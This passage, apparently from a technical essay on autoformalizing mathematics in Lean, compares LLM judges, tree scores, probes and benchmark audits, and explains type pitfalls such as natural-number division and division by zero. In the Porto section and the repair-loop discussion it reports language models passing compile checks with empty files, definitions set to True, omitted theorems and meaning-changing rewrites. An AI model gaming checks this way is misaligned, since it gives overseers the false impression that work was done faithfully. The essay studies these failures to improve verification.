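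Two of the four comparisons in Theo's judge use *back-translation*, which needs no reference. A translator that hasn't seen the source is less likely to read the intended meaning into the Lean text, but the method can still miss a mistake if the translator renders odd Lean as the ordinary theorem it resembles.

### Why two judges disagree by 26 to 37 points

Dai and colleagues judged the same outputs with both Opus and the tree score. The table gives the percentage of the 186 exercises that each method translated correctly according to each judge.

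| Method | Opus | Tree score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | 51.1 | 44.1 | 7.0 |
| Repair loop | 70.4 | 44.1 | 26.3 |
| Four samples, keep one that compiles | 70.4 | 43.5 | 26.9 |
| Typed intermediate form | 69.4 | 32.3 | 37.1 |

According to Opus, using the type checker adds about 19 points. According to the tree score it adds nothing.

Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to rewriting. To get Lean to accept a statement, the model moves hypotheses around, replaces one library concept with an equivalent one, or writes a function type in another notation. The tree score penalizes these changes, but Opus does not. In one of their examples, two statements differ only in whether they write a function type with an arrow or with "for all". Lean treats them as identical, but their similarity score was 0.143.

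They use the typed intermediate form as a probe for this explanation. Since a fixed program writes the Lean text, its style can't vary randomly from one output to the next, so they conclude that the 37-point difference comes from pressure to satisfy Lean. I would expect part of it to come from the fixed program itself,

 which writes every statement in one style whether or not that style resembles the reference. Comparing the tree scores before and after repair would separate the two explanations.

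The 7-point difference for single outputs also looks too small. For each method, the study reports how many good statements the tree score missed and how often Opus agreed with its approvals. Those figures imply that the tree score approved 61 of the 111 single outputs that compiled, but the 44.1% in the table corresponds to 82 statements, so the table seems to include some that don't compile. Counting only compiling statements, the difference still grows, from about 18 points for single outputs to between 31 and 39 for the other methods.

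It is harder to tell whether Opus is right about the rewrites. Structural changes are the largest group of disagreements after repair, and Dai and colleagues include in it statements that swap an implication for an equivalence, move one quantifier past another, or omit a hypothesis that looks redundant. Such changes are sometimes harmless and sometimes serious errors. If Opus was too lenient, the true numbers of false accepts are higher than 16 and 10. The study can't rule this out, because no human expert checked the verdicts. The tree score's reported 95% precision measures agreement with Opus, so it doesn't validate Opus. Dai and colleagues suggest a small expert audit.

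There is less evidence beyond DeepSeek V4-Pro. With two other models and a second benchmark, MiniF2F, the repair loop raised the compile rate in all six combinations, by 10 points on average, but for most of these the tree score was the only measure of meaning. The one exception was DeepSeek's single outputs on MiniF2F, which gave 163 good statements, 24 false accepts, 51 false rejects and 6 that failed on both counts. Of the accepted statements, 13% were wrong, close to the figure for ProofNet#. These counts also imply that 23% of the outputs failed to compile, but elsewhere the study reports 12.7% for the same model and benchmark.

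### Does repair produce more wrong statements?

Two other studies measured how the meaning of statements changes when a pipeline repairs them using only Lean's error messages. The table shows the share of compiling statements that each referee judged wrong.

| Study | Referee | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 7% |
| Dai and colleagues | Tree score | 45% | 50% |
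| Hirtz and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, four unanimous votes | 23% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in favor | 17% | 37% |

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used 227 statements from four university textbooks, for which no reference translation exists. GPT-5.2 working alone produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The error messages nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the number that compiled and were rejected rose from 9 to 76.

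Their figures are stronger evidence than the others because people checked them. In a version of the system with additional tools, 67 statements compiled but failed the judges. Three reviewers who didn't see the judges' verdicts read all 67, and the majority confirmed 54 as real errors. An expert also read a sample of 70 statements that both judges had accepted and found 67 correct. By these counts, about 60 of the 198 statements that compiled, or 30%, were wrong. In one of the wrong statements, the source says that a function turns every loop into a loop that can shrink to a point. The Lean version says only that for every loop there is some loop that can shrink to a point, which is always true.

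Different amounts of repair probably explain part of the difference from Dai and colleagues' results. Their loop allowed three rounds, and 60% of the statements compiled without any repair. Only 24% of GPT-5.2's statements compiled at first, and it could take up to 24 steps, so repair produced most of its accepted statements. When Zhang and colleagues gave the system error messages, 83% of the runs that took one or two steps ended in a faithful statement, compared with 12% of those that took 19 or more. The number of steps is therefore a useful warning sign, but this doesn't prove that long repair damages meaning, because difficult sentences take longer and would go wrong more often anyway.

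### Adding feedback about meaning

One remedy is to return criticism of the meaning along with the error messages, as *SAGE* does (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026). The system splits the translation into four stages, and a model called the rater then scores the result on criteria that include missing, wrong and extra components. A corrector receives both Lean's errors and the rater's criticism, and the loop ends only when the statement compiles and the rater accepts it.

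On 300 competition problems with worked solutions, repair using only error messages got 95.0% of the statements to compile. Sage's own rater approved 74.7% of all outputs, and the independent Gemma judge approved 75.0%. When the loop also included criticism of meaning, the rater approved 93.7% but Gemma only 77.3%, a gain of 19 points by the rater's scores and about 2 by Gemma's. Gemma may have overlooked some valid objections from the rater. But the loop runs until the rater approves, so the rater's scores would be high even if the statements hardly improved. This is a good reason not to evaluate a repair loop with the same judge that guides it.

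The outside judge, Gemma, has biases too. Most competition problems ask for a value, and without a worked solution the translator has to guess it or state only that such a value exists. In this setting, the criticism of meaning helped more, raising Gemma's approval from 42.7% to 50.3%. A simpler system that wrote each statement in one go and then used the same two kinds of feedback scored 55.3%, but 71% of its statements contained a guessed answer, compared with 2.7% for Sage. Gemma's instructions included examples that favor explicit answers, and in 77% of its rejections of Sage's statements, it objected that the answer was missing. Gemma wrongly rejected some of these statements.

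Hirtz and colleagues also compared their rater with human labels. On 45 deliberately difficult cases, it agreed with the majority of three Lean experts 71.1% of the time. On two public sets of 859 and 3,752 labeled pairs, its accuracy was 85.7% and 88.8%, where always giving the more common answer would have scored 66.4% and 69.6%. Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on the larger set, so the two methods can be compared there. The rater accepted 81% of the correct statements, against 48% for BEq+, but 18% of the statements it accepted were wrong, against 2%. Pipelines that can't tolerate false accepts should use the proof-based test where a reference exists, and the rater may be better for those that need volume.

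### Statements with deliberate errors

The studies described so far rely on mistakes that models happen to make. Mohammad and Sheikh introduced errors deliberately, so that they would know the right verdict without needing a judge. Their benchmark, DriftBench, alters correct Lean statements by fixed rules, such as dropping a hypothesis, reordering quantifiers or changing a type.

One of their examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches its maximum. The correct statement says that there is a point *x* in the set such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in the set. Swapping the quantifiers gives the statement that for every *y* there is an *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*), which is trivial because *x* can be *y*. Omitting the hypothesis that the set is nonempty from the correct statement makes it false, but all three versions compile.

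The table shows how many of the altered statements each test caught while flagging about 3% of the correct ones (2% for the type check).

| Test | Altered statements caught | Altered types caught |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | 11.4% | 31% |
| Attempt to prove the statement | 41.2% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 40% |
| LLM judge | 63.3% | 42% |
| Probes | 89.6% | 66% |

The type check caught 31% of the altered types and at most 7% of any other kind of error. It caught far fewer of most kinds of error than the other tests did, and fewer altered types than an LLM judge did. Trying to prove the statement caught 62% of the dropped hypotheses, because a theorem without its hypothesis is often false and so has no proof. This test did badly on altered types because the changed statement is often still provable.

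Mohammad and Sheikh propose testing candidate statements with probes. A model writes short claims that should follow from the sentence and others that should not. The system translates these into Lean and tries to derive each one from the candidate statement, and any unexpected result counts against the statement. To find probes for a particular mistake, a script introduces that mistake into the sentence, and the model looks for claims that follow from only one of the two versions. The method costs about 26 times as much as a type check, or 8 times if the system chooses its probes adaptively. An LLM judge costs twice as much.

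The share of passed statements that are wrong also depends on how often the translator errs. Mohammad and Sheikh report that a strong translation model changed the meaning in 19.4% of its outputs. If the rates in the table carried over to such a model, about 18% of the statements that passed the type check would be wrong, compared with 8% after an LLM judge and 2.5% after the probes. They may not carry over, since a script's mistakes are tidier than a model's. On 384 statements that a model had written and two experts had labeled, the probes agreed with the experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance). The LLM judge reached 0.58.

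The paper's results call for some caution because it contains errors. The abstract credits the type check with catching 41.2%, but the results section gives that figure for the proof attempt. The benchmark is described as having 2,183 pairs, but the breakdown by subject adds up to 2,132. One case study is also wrong. The original theorem is that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if only the identity maps to the identity, then no two elements map to the same place. The candidate replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses. It passed the type checker, and the probes found no difference. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the replacement as a change of convention that no probe could detect, but the monoid version is false. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, yet it sends both (1,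 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

### Newer models and what a rejection means

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the strongest available, and false rejects have become rarer. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 227 statements, with one output per statement and no tools. Of these outputs, 94.3% and 96.0% compiled, compared with 24% for GPT-5.2 under the same conditions. The type checker therefore rejected few of the newer models' outputs, though both models may have seen the statements in training because the textbooks are public.

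GPT-5.2, acting as the only judge, accepted 83.3% of the statements from each model and rejected 54 that compiled. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review these rejections with access to Lean, and had GPT-6.1 Sol check the reviews. Only 4 of the 54 turned out to be translation errors. Most of the rest were mistakes by the judge, and some came from source sentences that were themselves false or ambiguous. Claude's review is weak evidence because it was assessing its own translations, but part of the finding doesn't depend on it. Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent in nine pairs to which GPT-5.2 had given different grades.

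The arithmetic of rare errors explains much of this. Suppose that a share *e* of the compiling statements is wrong, and that the judge rejects a share *f* of the right ones and accepts a share *m* of the wrong ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

If *f* and *m* are both 10%, then 79% of the rejections are real errors when 30% of the statements are wrong, but only 8% are when 1% of the statements are wrong. A judge that was useful for checking GPT-5.2 therefore mostly raises false alarms on a much better translator, and a pipeline that sends every rejected statement back for repair would mostly rewrite correct ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't review the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted from the two newer models, so the false-accept rate for those models is unknown.

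## Type errors that compile

Some wrong statements pass the type checker because every expression in them has a valid type, but not the one the author intended. Lean then computes a definite value for an expression that means something else on paper or has no value there. In the examples below, the keyword `example` states a claim without naming it, and the text after `:=` is the proof.

### Natural numbers where real numbers were meant

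```lean
example : 1 / 2 = 0 := rfl
example : 2 - 3 = 0 := rfl
```

For natural numbers, Lean accepts `rfl` as a proof of both `10 / 4 = 2` and `5 - 10 = 0`, because `rfl` computes both sides of an equation. Dividing or subtracting natural numbers in Lean has to produce another natural number, so division drops the remainder and subtraction stops at zero. *Natural numbers*, a page of Lean's official documentation, gives both examples. Writing `(5 : Int) - 10` makes both numbers integers, and the result is −5.

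The division sign therefore stands for two operations that can give different results. Dividing 1 by 2 as natural numbers and converting the result to a fraction gives 0, while converting first gives 1/2. In a discussion among Lean users (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), a beginner suggested that Lean should at least print a warning. Riccardo Brasca answered that a separate symbol for natural-number division would be awkward, since people want 4/2 = 2, and advised beginners to avoid dividing or subtracting natural numbers.

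Language models often don't follow that advice. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited the Lean benchmarks that researchers use to test automatic provers. One problem in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 statements, compares the set *M* of numbers *a*² + 1 with the set *N* of numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. Since the second expression equals (*b* − 2)² + 1, *M* is {2, 5, 10, …} and *N* is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so *N* contains *M*. The Lean statement uses natural numbers, so for *b* = 1, 2 and 3 the subtraction *b*² − 4*b* stops at zero and the expression gives 5. This makes *N* {5, 10, 17, …}, which lacks the number 2, so *M* now contains *N* and the statement to be proved is false.

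### Numerals that nobody gave a type

In the last example the author at least declared the numbers as natural. Often nobody declares anything. When nothing in the surrounding text fixes the type of a numeral such as `2`, Lean takes it to be a natural number. One of the cases that Ammanamanchi and colleagues use in their audit instructions asks for the smallest integer *n* such that 1/2 < *n*/9. The answer is 5, and the formal statement looks like a direct transcription:

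```lean
theorem smallest : IsLeast {n | 1 / 2 < n / 9} 5 := by
  sorry
```

With natural-number division, 1/2 is 0, so the condition 1/2 < *n*/9 becomes 0 < *n*/9. It fails at *n* = 5, because 5/9 is also 0, and first holds at *n* = 9.

Sometimes this kind of mistake shows up quickly. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a user wanted to show that some negative number has a square below 1, chose −1/2, and wrote the step (−1/2)² = 1/4. Lean treated the numbers as integers and rounded −1/2 down to −1 and 1/4 down to 0. The step became (−1)² = 0, which is false, so the proof failed. A generated statement with the same mistake can go unnoticed in a dataset until someone tries to prove it.

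Reading the text more carefully doesn't always help, because Lean's display can hide the types too. In the thread *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025), one user described a goal and a hypothesis that both appeared as `y ^ 3 = 10`, but Lean wouldn't accept one as proof of the other because the exponent was a real number in one and a natural number in the other. Voss started the list partly because another user had said that AI researchers needed a guide to Lean's pitfalls.

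### Conversions that Lean inserts

Lean converts a natural number to a real number without being asked when a real number is required. Such a conversion is called a *coercion*. It is harmless in itself, but its position matters:

```lean
def gap (front rear : ℕ) := front - rear
example : (gap 2 3 : ℝ) = 0 := by simp [gap]
example (front rear : ℕ) : (0 : ℝ) ≤ gap front rear :=
  Nat.cast_nonneg _
```

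Suppose `front` is the position in metres of the rear bumper of one car and `rear` is the position of the front bumper of the car behind it. If `front` is 2 and `rear` is 3, the cars overlap by a metre, so the gap should be −1. But `gap` subtracts them as natural numbers, which gives 0, and Lean converts only that result to a real number. If the subtraction were written directly where Lean expects a real number, Lean would convert 2 and 3 first and get −1.

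The last claim is a safety specification, "the gap between the cars is never negative". Its proof is a library fact about natural numbers, so the claim holds for every pair of positions, including those where the cars have crashed.

### How version C gets its proof

Version C of the braking example combines two of these mistakes. It declares the speed and the deceleration as natural numbers, and the bare `1 / 2` then has nothing to make it anything else:

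```lean
theorem stops_within_35 (v a : ℕ) (hv : v = 20) (ha : a = 5) :
    1 / 2 * v ^ 2 / a ≤ 35 := by
  simp
```

Lean's simplifier, `simp`, simplifies the left side from the inside out. It replaces 1/2 with 0, then 0 · *v*² with 0, then 0/*a* with 0, which leaves 0 ≤ 35, a true statement. The kernel rechecks these steps and accepts them because each one is correct.

The proof never uses *v* = 20 or *a* = 5. Without those hypotheses, Lean also proves the stronger claim

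```lean
theorem stops_at_once (v a : ℕ) : 1 / 2 * v ^ 2 / a = 0 := by simp
```

which says that every car stops in no distance at all, whatever its speed and brakes.

Reordering the formula as *v*²/(2*a*) hides the problem without fixing it, because the result is exact only when the division leaves no remainder. On the wet road, with *a* = 3, the formula gives 400/6 = 66, although the car needs 66.7 m. One could then prove in Lean that the car stops within 66 m. This 70 cm error is harder to notice than a stopping distance of zero, and it could matter more in a specification with a narrow margin.

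### Division by zero and roots of negative numbers

Changing every type to ℝ removes the rounding, but real-number formulas have gaps of their own. Mathlib fills them with fixed values, a convention called *totalized arithmetic*:

```lean
example (v : ℝ) : v ^ 2 / (2 * 0) = 0 := by simp
example : Real.sqrt (20 ^ 2 - 2 * 5 * 45) = 0 :=
  Real.sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos (by norm_num)
```

In the first line, the brakes have failed, so the deceleration *a* is 0 and the car never stops. The stopping distance is mathematically undefined, but Lean evaluates it to 0 m, so a specification that covers *a* = 0 rates a car without brakes as the safest.

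Solving *vt* − *at*²/2 = *d* for the time the car takes to travel a distance *d* gives *t* = (*v* − √(*v*² − 2*ad*))/*a*. For a point 45 m ahead, the number under the root is 400 − 450 = −50, and there is no real solution because the car stops before it gets there. Lean sets the root to 0, so the formula gives *t* = 4 seconds, which is when the car comes to rest at 40 m. A theorem built on this formula would wrongly imply that the car reaches 45 m.

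Stranger cases come from maxima over a restricted range. Floris van Doorn gave an example in Voss's thread. The least upper bound of all real numbers below −3 should be −3, but in the most natural Lean notation it is 0. Lean takes the bound over *all* real numbers and uses the default value 0 for every number that fails the condition, and 0 is larger than anything below −3. A specification about the worst case over a set of scenarios could go wrong in the same way.

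### Why the functions always return a value

In Lean, a function from real numbers to real numbers has to return a real number for every input, so division by zero has to return one too. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq, has the same constraint. A reply to Tiwari in *Division and Mod by 0* explains that Rocq users can't define a partial function, and that returning a fixed value was the simplest way to handle division by zero.

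Division could instead require a proof that the divisor is not zero, or return a value of a type that includes "no result". In Voss's thread, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who wrote a widely cited explanation of the convention, discusses the corresponding choices for addition in bounded number types and finds both inconvenient. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jireh Loreaux invites a sceptic to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with proof-carrying division, which requires separate proofs that 3, 5 and the sum are not zero.

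Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, considers the more radical option of changing the logic to add a third truth value, "undefined". Even *x* = *x* would then hold only when *x* is defined, and mathematicians would have to give up classical logic for little benefit.

Returning 0 keeps the algebra simple. Buzzard's standard example, in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), is (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *a*/*c* + *b*/*c*. Both sides are 0 when *c* is 0, so users and automatic tactics can apply the law without proving *c* ≠ 0. Lean's library still requires a proof that *b* ≠ 0 to conclude that (*a*/*b*) · *b* = *a*, and a proof that *x* is not negative to conclude that (√*x*)² = *x*. This is why 1/0 = 0 doesn't lead to a contradiction. Multiplying both sides by 0 gives (1/0) · 0 = 0, and the left side can't be simplified to 1 because that law requires a nonzero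 denominator.

In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), James Hanson objects to the defence that nothing in mathematics is "undefined", since mathematicians use the word all the time. The person Loreaux was answering worried that a reader who sees a formula for an integral will assume the integral exists. Loreaux granted the risk but considered it worth taking, because the convention never makes an invalid proof valid. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, agrees that the definition is consistent but adds that a good choice for a theorem prover may be a poor one for a programming language.

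The defence is sound for proofs of statements that somebody has read carefully, but it is less reassuring when a machine writes the statements. A missing condition usually comes to light when a proof needs a law that requires it. If the default value happens to make the claim true, the proof needs no such law and the condition never comes up.

### Misspelt names

```lean
theorem stops_within_45 (v a d : ℝ) (hv : v = 20) (ha : a = 5)
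    (hd : D = v ^ 2 / (2 * a)) : d ≤ 45 := by
  sorry
```

The third hypothesis should define the distance `d`, but it uses a capital `D`, which nobody declared. By default, Lean adds an undeclared name in a theorem's header as a variable if it can infer the type. Here it silently adds a real number `D`, so the hypothesis describes `D` and nothing constrains `d`. The source sentence, "the car stops within 45 m", is true, but the theorem now has no proof because it claims that every real number is at most 45.

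The `autoImplicit` feature saves experienced users some typing. A stricter setting accepts only names made of one character and optional digits, which would catch a misspelt word but not `D`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching the feature off entirely for machine-written statements, so that the mistake produces an error at once. Each project chooses its own setting, so the same text can compile in one and fail in another.

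### Empty definitions and contradictory assumptions

A model that doesn't know how to define a concept can write a definition with no content:

```lean
def StopsWithin (v a limit : ℝ) : Prop := True
theorem car_stops : StopsWithin 20 5 35 := trivial
```

`Prop` is the type of claims, and `True` is a claim that always holds. The definition takes a speed, a deceleration and a limit but ignores all three. Someone who looks only at the theorem's last line would think it was about a car.

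The assumptions can also do the damage. Suppose a model expresses "the car stops" by adding the hypothesis that the speed is zero, using the same variable as for the speed before braking:

```lean
theorem stops_within_35 (v a : ℝ) (hv : v = 20) (ha : a = 5)
    (hstop : v = 0) : v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ 35 := by
  linarith
```

No number is both 20 and 0, so no car satisfies the theorem's assumptions, which makes the theorem *vacuous*. Contradictory assumptions imply any conclusion, so the proof would still work if 35 were replaced with 0.001.

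Real cases are subtler and often involve default values. One FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive *n*, the terms *a*_*d* over all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2ⁿ. In the Lean version, this condition applies to every *n*, including 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, the sum over an empty set is 0, and 2⁰ is 1, so for *n* = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1.

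One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, had a similar fault. It involves an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is *N*, which was formalized as the condition that no number below *N* is a period. But 0 is below *N* and counts as a period in Lean, because shifting a word by zero letters leaves it unchanged, so the problem's assumptions contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model-written proof that derives the contradiction in a few lines and never deals with the words. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement. Requiring the smaller number to be positive is enough to fix it.

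### Looking for the missing guard

These faults follow recognizable patterns, so a program can search for them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a set of such checkers in Lean. The checkers inspect each statement after elaboration, when Lean has already determined the type of every numeral and inserted every conversion, so a hidden natural-number subtraction is as visible as an explicit one.

To avoid flagging every division, the program tries to prove that each risky operation is safe. The condition it must prove is called the *guard*. For `a / b` the guard is *b* ≠ 0, for a natural-number subtraction `a - b` it is *b* ≤ *a*, and for a square root it is that the input is not negative. The program tries looking for the guard among the hypotheses, simplifying, and linear arithmetic, and raises a warning only if all three fail. In version C, the hypothesis *a* = 5 implies *a* ≠ 0, so the division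 by *a* would raise no warning. A separate check looks for divisions of literal numbers that lose a remainder, such as the paper's example of 1/4. It would catch the 1/2 in version C if it covers natural numbers as well as integers, but the paper's descriptions leave this unclear.

The audit covered 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all. The table shows some of the results. A fault is *proven* if the program produced a mechanical certificate for it, such as a counterexample, a contradiction among the assumptions or an axiom in the file.

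| Benchmark | Problems | Warnings | Proven faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet# | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, later revision of the same | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Across all versions, the checkers raised 4,833 warnings and proved 398 faults. Unguarded division was the most common warning (1,518), followed by natural-number subtraction (796). Some versions are copies or subsets of others, so neither total is an error rate. Half of the proven faults (199) are axioms in ProverBench, and another 79 are counterexamples.

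In the two miniF2F rows, the later revision has fewer than half as many proven faults but more warnings, so the two counts are only loosely related. A warning means only that the program couldn't find a guard. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 13 of them (24%) to be false alarms. The tactics can miss a guard that is part of a type, such as the type of positive real numbers, or inside another definition. The statements behind the other 42 warnings had no guard, but they aren't all necessarily wrong. For example, the rule for dividing a sum is true without a guard.

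To reduce false alarms, the team asked language models to look for the guards that the tactics had missed. The most accurate, Gemini 3.0 Flash, judged 83% of the warnings correctly, compared with 76% for treating every warning as real. Filtering with GPT-5.2 cut the ProverBench warnings from 427 to 277, and the paper reports that no known real ones were lost. That is hard to reconcile with its own test, in which GPT-5.2 dismissed 7 of the 42 real warnings. The count of 427 also exceeds the 370 warnings of all kinds in the main results. The filter may still help decide which warnings a person reads first, but deleting the ones it dismisses would lose some real faults.

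Faults of this kind make provers look either weaker or stronger than they are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven faults. Two provers had solved none of the faulty versions, which were impossible to prove, but they solved 3 and 2 of the corrected ones. Weakened statements inflate success rates, and the provers' rates fell when the team moved from ProofNet to the corrected ProofNet#.

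### Five failures behind five guards

Checks can also apply to a whole file. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes a system that translates theorems from research papers into Lean to check whether they are new. The first test of a translation was whether the file compiled, and Porto kept having to add conditions.

In the first run, all five files were empty, and an empty file compiles. Porto therefore required at least one substantive declaration. The model then defined the property of being a congruent number (the area of a right triangle with rational sides) as `True`. After Porto told it not to trivialize definitions, the model wrote a correct definition for the same paper but left out the theorem.

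The fourth failure was a `sorry` inside a definition. For the braking car, this would look like

```lean
noncomputable def stoppingDistance (v a : ℝ) : ℝ := sorry
```

followed by a perfectly formed theorem about `stoppingDistance`. A ban on `sorry` would stop this, but a system that formalizes only statements has to allow the word where the proof is missing. Lean has another keyword, `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without a proof and without making it available as a fact. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend it for benchmarks. With it, a pipeline could forbid `sorry` everywhere, and a placeholder in a definition would no longer look like an ordinary missing proof.

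In the fifth case, every definition was right, but the Lean statement contained only one direction of the "if and only if" that the paper proved.

Porto then read the seven translations that had compiled in a later test and found four faithful. One of the others defined a random event as the set of all outcomes, which makes the event certain. The sample is tiny, and Porto was the only reader. All four faithful translations came from papers that had also been used to choose the translation model, so the success rate is weak evidence about other papers.

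Porto concludes that no automatic test can settle whether a definition is acceptable and that human auditing can't be eliminated. That is right as a general limit, but it understates the value of partial tests. For example, the auxiliary lemmas in Theo would catch the empty definition of a congruent number, because 1 is not a congruent number and nobody can prove that under a definition every number satisfies. They would also catch the certain event, if somebody wrote down a case in which it shouldn't occur.

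### Trying to prove the opposite

Most statements have the form "if the assumptions hold, then so does the conclusion". A prover can test such a statement in two ways. It can look for values that satisfy the assumptions but violate the conclusion. If it finds any, the statement is false. It can also try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, the statement is vacuous.

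The checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues look for counterexamples by trying small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10 and short lists, and for contradictions by running the simplifier and linear arithmetic on the assumptions. Isabelle has had stronger tools for years. Nitpick translates a claim into a form in which a logic solver can search for finite counterexamples, and Quickcheck tries random values. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that adapting such tools to Lean is difficult because Lean's type system is richer.

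Failing to find a contradiction proves little, since the prover may just be too weak. There is a better test when one can name an example that satisfies all the assumptions:

```lean
example : ∃ v a : ℝ, v = 20 ∧ a = 5 := ⟨20, 5, rfl, rfl⟩
```

This proves that the assumptions of the braking theorem are consistent. With the extra assumption *v* = 0, no such example exists, so a model asked to supply one would fail. The test requires one more short proof for each statement, although the example may be hard to construct when the assumptions are about complicated objects.

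A counterexample needs interpretation, because the faithful translation of the braking sentence has one:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ v a : ℝ, v = 20 → a = 5 → v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ 35 := by
  intro h
  have h40 := h 20 5 rfl rfl
  norm_num at h40
```

The proof substitutes the two numbers to get 40 ≤ 35, which Lean confirms is false. In a benchmark of known theorems, a refuted statement means that the translation or the source is wrong, so it is reasonable to discard it. But when someone is checking whether a car meets its specification, the refutation is the result they were looking for, so a pipeline should keep the statement.

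Neither test catches version C, because its assumptions are consistent and its conclusion is true. Its proof works without the assumptions, and deleting each assumption in turn and rechecking the proof can expose this. Version A, *v*/(2*a*) ≤ 35, passes even that test. Its values are real numbers, its divisor isn't zero, and its proof needs both the speed and the deceleration. The error is that it compares a time with a distance, which the type ℝ doesn't distinguish.

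## Encoding dimensions and units in a proof assistant

If times and lengths had different types, the type checker would reject version A's comparison of 2 seconds with 35 metres. Several people have written such types, mostly in Lean in 2025. Their designs differ in what the type records and in how easily a user can bypass the check.

### The arithmetic of exponents

*Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) defines dimensions in Lean as functions from base dimensions, such as length, time and mass, to exponents, and proves that they form an abelian group under multiplication. This means that the order and grouping of factors don't matter, multiplying by a pure number (all exponents zero) leaves a dimension unchanged, and every dimension has an inverse with the signs of its exponents reversed. A program needs these laws to show that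 mass × length / time² and mass × (length / time²) are the same dimension.

Take force = mass × acceleration, with a mass of 2 kg and an acceleration of 3 m/s². In the order length, time, mass, the exponents are:

- mass: (0, 0, 1);
- acceleration: (1, −2, 0);
- mass × acceleration: (1, −2, 1), which is the dimension of force.

The numbers multiply separately to give 6, and the unit kg·m/s² is the newton, so the force is 6 N.

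The exponents also determine how the number changes with the units. In grams, centimetres and seconds, the mass is 2,000, the acceleration is 300 and the force is 600,000. Multiplying the 6 by 100 for the one power of length and by 1,000 for the one power of mass gives the same result. In general, if one old unit of length, time or mass equals λ_L, λ_T or λ_M new ones, a number with exponents (*l*, *t*, *m*) is multiplied by λ_L^*l* · λ_T^*t* · λ_M^*m*.

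Addition is harder to encode because it makes sense only for equal dimensions, while a Lean function has to return something for every input. Bobbin (2022), in *Dimensional Analysis Community Input*, asked other Lean users for help with this problem. Most of the Lean designs took shape in a later discussion, *physical units*, which Walck (2025) started. There Bobbin described a draft in which the sum of two different dimensions was an unspecified dimension. A user could write "velocity + time = force" without an error, although nobody could prove that the two sides had the same dimension. Eric Wieser noted that, with this draft, Lean could no longer compute such sums or treat addition as commutative. The published version puts the dimension in the type instead, so the mismatched sum doesn't compile.

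### Tao's unit system

The mathematician Terence Tao had posted a system of that kind in the same thread in July 2025, written "for fun". A quantity of dimension `d` has the type `Scalar d`. It stores a single real number, `val`, which is its value in standard units, and only the type records the dimension. According to the documentation, *Analysis.Misc.UnitsSystem*, addition takes two quantities of the same type `Scalar d`, while multiplying a `Scalar d₁` by a `Scalar d₂` gives a `Scalar (d₁ + d₂)`. In this style, the force example looks like this:

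```lean
example (F : Force) (m : Mass) (a : Acceleration)
    (law : F = m * a)
    (mass_val : m = 2 • kilogram)
    (acc_val : a = 3 • meter / second**2) :
    F = 6 • newton := by
  sorry
```

The dot scales a quantity by a pure number. Before Lean accepts `F = m * a`, it adds the dimension exponents of `m` and `a` and checks that they match those of a force. Replacing the acceleration with a speed would cause a type error. The proof uses a library theorem that two quantities of the same dimension are equal exactly when their stored numbers are equal, so only 2 · 3 = 6 remains to be proved.

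Tao also provides a larger type, `Formal`, that contains sums of unlike quantities, such as "20 metres plus 4 seconds", which can't be simplified further. Algebra is easier in `Formal` because all quantities share one type and Lean's ordinary tactic for rings works. However, an equation between a time and a length also compiles in `Formal`, and it is false unless both are zero. If a model put such an equation among a theorem's assumptions, the theorem would usually be vacuous.

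Some physically correct formulas fail to type-check because of their notation. The type of *v*² depends on the exponent. Lean's usual power operator, `^`, doesn't allow this, so the library uses `**` instead. A language model trained on Mathlib will probably write `v ^ 2` and get an error.

The faults described under totalized arithmetic also remain. The library divides quantities by dividing their numbers, so a car with zero braking deceleration still gets a stopping distance of 0 m, now with the correct dimension. Version C's rounding can also recur, because the library lets anything that can scale a real number, including a natural number, scale a quantity. An unannotated `(1 / 2) • x` can therefore still mean zero times `x`.

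### Equal by computation or equal by proof

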